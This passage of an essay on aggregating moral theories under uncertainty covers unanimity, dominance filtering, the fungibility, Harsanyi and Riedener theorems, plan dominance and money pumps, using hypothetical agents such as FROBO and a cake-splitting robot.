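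- *Act utilitarianism* judges each action by its consequences. It scores left 1 and right 0.
- *Two-level utilitarianism* follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the room on the right, which scores 3. It has no rule for the insulin, so it calculates, and left scores 4.

Both theories rank left above right. FROBO starts with a degree of belief of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second, and with those weights left wins by 2.2 to 1.2. But FROBO has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. It therefore adjusts its degrees of belief separately for each action:

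1. It gives each theory's score for each action a reliability of 0.1 if the score depends on a calculation, and 1 if it comes from a rule.
2. It multiplies each degree of belief by the reliability. For left this gives 0.06 and 0.04, and for right it gives 0.06 and 0.4.
3. It rescales each pair of numbers to add up to 1, and uses them as weights.

| | Weight for left | Score for left | Weight for right | Score for right |
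|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | **2.61** |

FROBO goes right, which violates weak unanimity. Fixed positive weights could never produce this result, since they never favour a dominated option.

Szabo and Modgil compare the result to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. For example, suppose a university has two departments. The one that is easier to get into admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and the other admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If four-fifths of the women apply to the harder department and four-fifths of the men apply to the easier one, the university admits 40% of women and 60% of men. The two theories correspond to the departments, the two rooms to women and men, and the weights to the shares of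 applicants.

Szabo and Modgil also prove that the context can make the worse action win even when every theory prefers the other action. This is possible whenever the context can shift the weights for each action in any way and some theory scores the worse action higher than another theory scores the better one. FROBO's theories meet the condition on scores, since one scores right at 3 and the other scores left at 1. If the context puts nearly all the weight for right on the 3 and nearly all the weight for left on the 1, right wins. Szabo and Modgil think this violation of unanimity is unproblematic and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. They don't claim that agents ought to adjust their beliefs in this particular way.

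The example doesn't give a strong reason to abandon unanimity. Both scores for left depend on unreliable calculations, but rescaling cancels the effect, so left keeps the same total as before. Right wins because its weight moves to the theory with higher scores. If we add 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, its ranking and the gap between the options stay the same, but left now wins by 8.2 to about 3.9. With fixed weights, adding 10 would never change the winner.

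FROBO does have good reason to be suspicious, because both theories rely on the same hurried forecast that the blockade will last. Their agreement is no evidence that the forecast is right. But it would be simpler to include that doubt in the scores. Suppose the insulin would save 24 people if the blockade lasts and nobody if it ends. Going left then saves more lives on average unless the chance of a lasting blockade is below 1 in 24. If FROBO thinks the chance is lower than that, act utilitarianism ranks going right higher, and FROBO no longer has to overrule both theories.

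### Filtering before choosing

The best defence of unanimity limits it to removing policies before people use another method to choose among the rest. If the list of policies is finite and every theory ranks all of them, each policy that strong unanimity removes is dominated by one on the front. A council that drops D can therefore offer B or E to anybody who objects. To defend D, the objector has to dispute the scores or appeal to a theory the council didn't include, and the council would learn something it should know from either objection.

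The filter also makes some later methods safer. It would remove the doomsday action that changed the result of variance voting in the trolley tests, and it would prevent Nash voting from choosing a dominated action. Using the filter doesn't commit the council to weights, a vote or a lottery for the rest of the decision.

This defence works only if the scores all rest on the same forecast and the ties are real. The list of theories can still be challenged, so the council should keep a record of the policies it removed. A new theory brings D back only if it ranks D above both B and E, and the council can ask whether any theory it takes seriously does that. All of this concerns a single choice among policies. A theorem by the philosopher Stefan Riedener requires unanimity over risks and whole plans, which is more demanding.

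## Whether consistency over risks and plans brings weights back

Suppose an agent gets two chances to change what it is doing. The first change would cost 3 points of welfare and gain 1 point of rights. The second would gain 1 point of welfare and cost 3 points of rights. Each time, the agent can also leave things as they are, so it has four possible plans:

| First change | Second change | Total effect |
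|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | (0, 0) |
| accept | refuse | (−3, 1) |
| refuse | accept | (1, −3) |
| accept | accept | (−2, −2) |

Neither option dominates the other in either choice alone. An agent that checks for dominance one choice at a time may therefore accept both changes and end up worse off on both objectives than if it had accepted neither. An agent with fixed linear weights never does this, because it would accept the first change only if its weight on welfare were at most 1/4, and the second only if that weight were at least 3/4.

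Keeping a running total doesn't prevent the loss. After the first change the agent is at (−3, 1), and the second would take it to (−2, −2), which is better on welfare but worse on rights. Doing nothing would have been better than (−2, −2) on both, but the agent gave up that option when it made the first change.

An agent can also fix this without weights. It can list the four plans before it starts, drop the last one, and pick any of the other three by whatever method it likes. Or it can follow a nonlinear rule, such as maximizing the lower of its two totals, which would lead it to refuse both changes. Both fixes assume that points add up across choices. If the first change protects one person's rights and the second violates another's, someone could deny that the two belong in one sum. The example is therefore a good reason to apply dominance to plans and not just to single choices, but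 showing that the agent needs a fixed exchange rate would take a longer argument.

### The fungibility theorem

Suppose an agent receives three offers that each add 1 point of rights but reduce welfare by 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. If it accepts only the third, it ends up at (−3, 1), when accepting only the first would have brought it to (−1, 1). To avoid this kind of waste, the agent must never accept an offer while refusing one that loses less welfare, so it accepts offers below some welfare loss and refuses those above it. It then behaves as if it had an exchange rate between welfare and rights, even if nobody chose one.

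*A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, generalizes this. It concerns a set of plans and a finite list of values, each of which gives every plan an expected score. The agent must also be able to mix plans: for any two plans and any proportion, some third plan has the corresponding average score on every value. Then for every undominated plan $\pi^*$ there are constants $c_i\ge 0$, not all zero, such that

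$$\sum_i c_i V_i^{\pi^*}\ \ge\ \sum_i c_i V_i^{\pi}\quad\text{for every available plan }\pi.$$

The geometry is the same as for stochastic policies, where linear weights could reach every point on the front. The difference is in the scope, because a plan here covers somebody's whole life and states what she would do after every possible sequence of observations. If her habits of choice add up to a dominated plan, some set of weights would usually serve all her values at least as well and at least one of them better. The ratio of two constants is then a price at which she should be willing to trade one value for another. (A companion post, *proof of fungibility theorem*, notes that an undominated plan may not exist, but that one does if the set of achievable scores is closed and bounded.)

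The theorem gives weights to each undominated plan, but it doesn't show that an agent needs weights to find such a plan. This is partly because weights can produce ties. With a weight of exactly 1/4 on welfare, accepting and refusing the first change score the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent chooses.

An agent that follows a lexicographic rule can also be perfectly consistent over plans without any finite exchange rate. If it puts rights first and uses welfare only to break ties, it accepts the first change, refuses the second and ends at (−3, 1), which is undominated. As with ethical embedding, the weights that reproduce its choice depend on which plans are available, and no positive weight on welfare is small enough to work for every list of plans.

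The theorem also relies on the agent being able to mix two plans by choosing between them at random at the outset. If a council forbids this, a policy like B can again be undominated without being best under any weights. The ban matters less to a council that cares about totals over many days, because alternating between A and C then beats B without randomness.

Wei Dai raised a more serious difficulty in the comments on the post. The weights may change with the available options. Suppose an agent wants at least 2 points of rights and otherwise as much welfare as possible, and each offer gives it one point of rights in return for some welfare. When three offers require 1, 2 and 3 points of welfare, it accepts the first two, as if a point of rights were worth at least 2 points of welfare. When they require 1, 1 and 1.5, it accepts the first two and refuses the third, as if a point of rights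 were worth at most 1.5. Both results are undominated, but no single exchange rate between rights and welfare fits both.

The author's reply is that an agent that can forecast its choices really makes only one, a plan covering all of them. Planning this way does change the result. If the two sets of offers are equally likely, the agent averages (−2.5, 2). It could instead accept only the offer with the smallest loss in the first set and everything in the second, which averages (−2.25, 2), a better result. That plan uses a single exchange rate of between 1.5 and 2. But in half of all cases it delivers only 1 point of rights, which is below the minimum the agent was supposed to guarantee. The reply therefore works only for somebody who cares about averages rather than a minimum every time.

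Dai also answered that a different forecast would lead to different weights, so no fixed weights reproduce the agent's general procedure. And if somebody has to find a good plan before she can work out which weights make it the best one, the weights didn't help her find it. The author added a note to the post conceding that the right weights depend on beliefs and that it isn't clear whether to use present or past beliefs.

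### Harsanyi's theorem

The fungibility theorem starts from a set of plans. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem starts from a ranking, and it fixes one set of weights for every choice the ranking covers. Harsanyi imagined a society whose members each rank lotteries, and an observer who ranks the same lotteries for the society as a whole. Everybody's ranking, including the observer's, satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

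- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Independence*: as before, mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change how they compare.
- *Continuity*: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

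One condition links the observer to the members. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the conclusion as

$$v=\sum_i a_i v_i+b,$$

where $v_i$ is the utility function that represents member $i$'s ranking of lotteries, $v$ represents the observer's, and $a_i$ and $b$ are constants. With strong unanimity as well, the weights $a_i$ can all be positive. The proof has three main steps:

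1. The axioms give each member, and the observer, a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries.
2. If two lotteries have the same utility for every member, they have the same utility for the observer. So the observer's utility depends only on the list of the members' utilities.
3. Everybody's utilities, including the observer's, mix in proportion when lotteries are mixed. So the observer's utility must be a weighted sum plus a constant, for the same reason that a single reward can reproduce only linear rankings of policies.

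If moral theories take the place of people and their scores serve as utilities, a single judgment can settle the choice among the five policies. Suppose a council thinks C is exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of (0, 0). C is worth 10 times the weight on rights, and the lottery is worth 8 times the weight on welfare, so a point of welfare is worth 1.25 points of rights. Measured in points of rights, E scores 13, A 12.5, C 10, B 9 and D 6.75. The council therefore has to choose E, even though its judgment didn't involve E.

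The theorem also rules out both ways a council might use a nonlinear formula to get balanced scores. A council that ranks options by the lower of their average scores (SER) prefers the coin toss between A and C to either policy. This violates independence, which doesn't allow a mixture to be better than both of its ingredients. A council that applies the formula to each run (ESR) satisfies independence but violates unanimity, because it prefers B to the coin toss even though the coin toss has higher average scores on both objectives. The council can still defend B by saying that respect for rights shouldn't be averaged over a gamble, but then the rights theory doesn't satisfy the axioms, and the theorem doesn't apply.

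### Riedener's version for moral theories

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, proves a similar result for somebody who doesn't know which theory of moral value is true. Each theory ranks prospects by how good they are. On top of these rankings there is an overall ranking, which takes into account the person's uncertainty about the theories. Riedener shows that if every theory's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking satisfies both the axioms and strong unanimity, then the overall ranking maximizes expected value:

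$$\sum_i p_i\,G_i(\text{option}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that theory $i$ is true and $G_i$ is the option's expected value according to that theory.

This excludes several otherwise reasonable views. One is *My Favourite Theory*, the view that people should follow whichever theory they find most plausible. On this view, someone who is 60% confident in the rights theory would have to call D and E equally good because they tie on rights, even though E is much better for welfare. Riedener argues that letting the second theory break ties would still violate at least one of the conditions, since any ranking that satisfies them all is a weighted sum.

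Riedener defines the exchange rate between theories from the overall ranking. If a difference in value on one theory counts as much in that ranking as a difference on another, the two differences are by definition the same size. So a council can't use the theorem to find out how much welfare is worth in terms of rights. The theorem shows only that if the council's overall judgments are complete and orderly enough, they already imply an exchange rate.

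Riedener's ranking has to be complete over a very wide range of cases. It includes prospects whose outcomes depend on which moral theory is true, such as a button, built by a demon who knows the answer, that benefits an animal on one theory and a human being on another. It also compares prospects in which the theories have different probabilities, although nobody can face a choice between those. Riedener thinks a good theory should cover these cases because they are conceivable. This is reasonable for a theory of value, but it makes completeness a much stronger demand than being able to choose among five policies.

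### Rejecting completeness

A defender of fronts rejects the completeness axiom. Suppose the council ranks A above C, and C above a 50% chance of A with a 50% chance of (0, 0), but has no view about where an 80% chance of A would rank. Its two firm judgments fit any weight on welfare between 1/2 and 2/3. All of these weights rank E above B, C and D, but some rank A above E and others rank E above A. The council can therefore eliminate B, C and D without settling on an exchange rate, but it needs a further reason, or a procedure, to choose between A and E. A set of utility functions can represent such preferences, but a single function can't.

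The council can satisfy the other axioms without weighing its objectives. A rule that prefers one lottery to another only if the first has a higher expected score on every objective satisfies transitivity, independence, continuity and weak unanimity, and fails only completeness. So these theorems can't show that consistency requires fixed weights without a separate argument that it requires complete preferences.

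Riedener addresses this problem in the thesis on which the book is based, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015). He argues that theories can generally be compared, but that some plausible ones may not be precisely comparable, and he extends the theorem to cover such cases.

### Sen's complaint

Sen had a different objection to Harsanyi, who took his theorem as support for utilitarianism. In passages that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen calls the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". Its utility numbers describe how people choose between lotteries, but nothing in the axioms implies that the numbers measure welfare, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

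The economist John Weymark raised a related problem, which is that a ranking of lotteries can be represented by more than one formula, and only some of these are weighted sums. If we square every score of the five policies, A becomes (100, 0) and E becomes (64, 9). The council's ranking stays the same, but its formula is now a weighted sum of the square roots of the new scores. Anyone who argues that morality is linear in welfare and rights would need a reason to prefer the original scores.

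Fleurbaey and Mongin answer this with a further assumption. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare, measured without reference to lotteries, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of lottery utilities must also represent the ranking. Given continuity and enough variety among people's preferences, the two sums can rank all outcomes the same way only if each person's lottery utility equals her welfare, apart from its unit and zero point. Lottery utilities therefore measure welfare, and any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must also maximize a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may be unequal, so the result stops short of full utilitarianism.

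This is a good answer for utilitarians, who already believe in such a sum, but it is much less useful for moral theories. There, it would have to assume that somebody can already add welfare and respect for rights on a common scale without considering any lotteries, which defenders of fronts doubt. For them, Sen's complaint still applies. The theorem shows that a council with an orderly, complete ranking can be described as maximizing a weighted sum. This description is far more informative than the function constructed earlier to make B come out best, because it fits the whole ranking and not just one pick. But it doesn't show that anybody chose the weights, or that the scores in a value vector are the right numbers to weight.

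### News about which theory is right

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, does not assume a complete ranking. He had previously defended My Favourite Theory, partly because it doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. He now describes a case in which the view leads to a plan that is worse according to every theory the person takes seriously.

A person gives equal credence to two theories. She knows that a new argument is about to be published and that it will favour one of them, but she doesn't know which. It will raise her credence in that theory from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4. She will then have to choose between a bold option and a compromise:

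| News favours | Bold option | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Second theory | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

The first number in each pair is the value according to the first theory, and the second is the value according to the second theory. My Favourite Theory tells her to take the bold option in both cases, since her favourite always prefers it. To evaluate that plan by the first theory, Gustafsson supposes that the theory is true. The news is then somewhat more likely to favour it, with a probability of 1/2 + ε, so the plan's expected value is

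$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\cdot 5+\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\cdot 1=3+4\varepsilon.$$

By symmetry, the result for the second theory is the same. Always compromising is worth 4 on each theory, which is more because ε is below 1/4. With ε at 0.1, the four possible plans come out like this:

| Plan | Value if the first theory is true | Value if the second theory is true |
|---|---|---|
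| Always bold | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Bold only if the news favours the first theory | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the news favours the second theory | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always compromise | 4 | 4 |

Gustafsson concludes that people should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value according to every theory in which they have some credence. This principle, *plan dominance*, needs no exchange rate between theories, because it compares plans within one theory at a time.

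My Favourite Theory still leads to a worse plan in a longer version of the case, where her options depend on a separate chance event instead of on the news (a link that may seem odd). The plan is worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, with ε below 1/3, while another plan is worth 6 on each.

Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid comparisons fail in the same way:

- *My Favourite Option* chooses whatever is most likely to be right.
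- The *Borda rule* gives each option points for the number of alternatives it beats on each theory, and weights the points by credence.
- *Expected normalized value* first stretches every theory's scale so that its best and worst available options are equally far apart.
- *Variance normalization* works like Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, but measures each theory's spread over the options available at the time.

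With only two options, all four rules pick the one favored by the theory with more credence. They don't take into account that the bold option gains 1 point on one theory and loses 3 on the other. Variance voting would avoid this problem if it used one typical spread for each theory in both situations, since the two spreads would be equal here. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the bold option then gains 0.6 and loses 1.2, so the agent compromises. But this works only because fixed spreads amount to a fixed exchange rate between the theories.

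Maximizing expected moral value also satisfies plan dominance, provided the exchange rate stays the same throughout. Gustafsson admits that the rate may be arbitrary. He says Riedener's theorem doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because many overall rankings satisfy its conditions and there seems to be no reason to adopt one over the others. He still thinks maximizing expected moral value might be the best approach, since even an arbitrary rate gives a person's choices a structure that prevents this kind of loss. The only alternative he mentions at the end is that rationality might require people to be certain of one moral theory.

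His argument doesn't refute somebody who keeps a front. He claims more generally that, without comparisons between theories, a conscientious person has little choice but to follow the more credible theory. A person with incomplete preferences could instead compromise every time, because the bold option and the compromise are both undominated whatever the news is. But if she considers each choice separately, her preferences also allow her to be bold every time. To be safe, she would have to compare the four plans before the news arrives.

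### When the parties have different forecasts

In Gustafsson's case, the exchange rate stays fixed while the credences change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a case where fixed weights are themselves dominated. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

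If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob get 20 each. Suppose they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 based on their own forecast, so both prefer this plan to splitting.

No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake will carry out this plan. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because splitting scores 20 and giving either owner the whole cake scores 15. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3 and Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3, ignoring the colour either way. At exactly 2/3 or 1/3, two options tie and the colour could decide between them, but Critch and Russell prove that one owner would still do worse than under the bet.

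A robot can carry out the plan if its weights change with what it observes. It starts with equal weights and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. With the weights rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1, a whole cake for Alice is worth 27, a split is worth 20 and a whole cake for Bob is worth 3. The update changes how much each owner's interests count, although the calculation looks like an ordinary update of beliefs. Critch and Russell show that Pareto-optimal plans in general require such shifts when the parties' forecasts differ, and that the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result, when the forecasts are the same.

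The weights do stay fixed in one sense. Before the robot has observed anything, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities, each calculated from that owner's own forecast. The changing weights in later decisions follow from this sum. So the result doesn't help anyone who hoped to avoid weights altogether, but it does show that a robot whose weights never change can choose a plan that both owners expect to be worse than another available plan.

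It isn't obvious that moral objectives should be treated like Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob are agreeing to a bet, and at least one of them must be wrong about the odds. Whatever forecast they shared, the bet would give them an average total of 30, while splitting would give them 40. Mongin would call their agreement spurious. Two owners may still have a right to make such a bet with their own cake. But the two teams of analysts scored B for welfare and for rights using different forecasts, and the same reasoning would give rights more weight whenever the rights team had predicted behaviour better. Good predictions are a reason to trust that team's forecasts, but they don't make rights more important. The teams should agree on a forecast first, and if they do, this reason for changing the weights disappears.

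### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. A council that can't rank C and E also can't rank C and E⁺, the slightly better version of E worth (8.1, 3). Suppose the agent is running E⁺:

1. Somebody proposes a change to C. The council doesn't think C is worse, so it may agree.
2. Later, somebody proposes a change from C to E. The council doesn't think E is worse than C, so it may agree again.

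The agent now runs E, which is worse than E⁺ by the council's own standards. It has lost a tenth of a point of welfare and gained nothing in return, and it could lose much more through a series of such trades.

The pump is weaker than the one that works against cyclical preferences, which give a person a reason to make each trade. The council's preferences permit both trades but give it no reason to make either, so it could refuse both and avoid the loss. Still, a council that expects many such proposals would be careless to rely on luck, and it can protect itself in several ways.

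*Resolute choice* means choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. The council would notice that "change to C, then to E" ends worse than keeping E⁺, and would choose another plan. Alternatively, the council can refuse any option worse than one it has already passed up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule of this kind in defence of incomplete preferences. After giving up E⁺ for C, the council may stay with C but may not move to E. The same rule prevents the loss of (−2, −2), because the agent has already passed up doing nothing, which is better.

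| Method | Two changes | E⁺ to C to E | News about the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take any undominated option each time | can lose | can lose | can lose |
| Refuse what is worse than an option already passed up | safe | safe | can lose |
| Choose an undominated plan and stick to it | safe | safe | safe |
| Use one fixed exchange rate | safe | safe | safe |

The refusal rule fails in Gustafsson's case because the person there makes only one choice. If the news favours the first theory, she passes up (4, 4) and takes (5, 1), which isn't worse on both counts. The plan is bad because of what she would have done in the choice she never faced, and a record of past offers can't show that. The rule also lets an agent make a worse series of trades than it could have made. Suppose an agent gives up 3 points of welfare for a point of rights, then refuses to give up 1 more for a second point. It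 hasn't ended up with anything worse than what it turned down, but it would have done better to refuse the first offer and accept the second.

Remembering past options creates its own problem. Two agents that run C and receive a proposal to change to E may have to respond differently because one of them used to run E⁺. Gustafsson holds that options an agent can no longer reach shouldn't affect what it ought to do now. The council could answer that it doesn't rank C and E, so the rule never makes it choose the one it ranks lower. That answer is convincing only while the two stay unranked. If the council later learns something that makes E clearly better than C, refusing E because of a policy that is no longer available would be a mistake, so the rule needs an exception for such cases.

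Resolute choice works in all three examples, but only if the council foresees the choices it will face. Gustafsson raises two further objections to a resolute version of My Favourite Theory. The first is that somebody who sticks to an old plan ignores the moral evidence she has received since. The second is that it is hard to see why the time when she made the plan should have special authority. The first objection has less force when preferences are incomplete. If the council planned always to compromise, both options are still undominated after the news, so it can keep to the plan without choosing something it now considers worse. The second objection is harder to answer, particularly when the council's membership has changed since it made the plan.

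With a fixed exchange rate, the council needs neither a memory nor a detailed plan, and it can take new evidence into account by changing the credences. But somebody has to choose the rate and keep it, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Riedener's gives any reason to choose one positive rate over another. The council also can no longer leave hard cases unranked, and it may have to act on a precise number that none of its members believes.

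The advantage of a fixed rate is greatest when many copies of an agent act separately. Suppose one copy accepts the change worth (−3, 1) in one city, and another accepts the change worth (1, −3) in the next. Together they produce (−2, −2), a loss on both objectives, though neither copy's own choice was a loss on both and neither can see the total. The copies could avoid this by sharing a record of their choices or following a joint plan. If they all use the same exchange rate, they avoid it without communicating.
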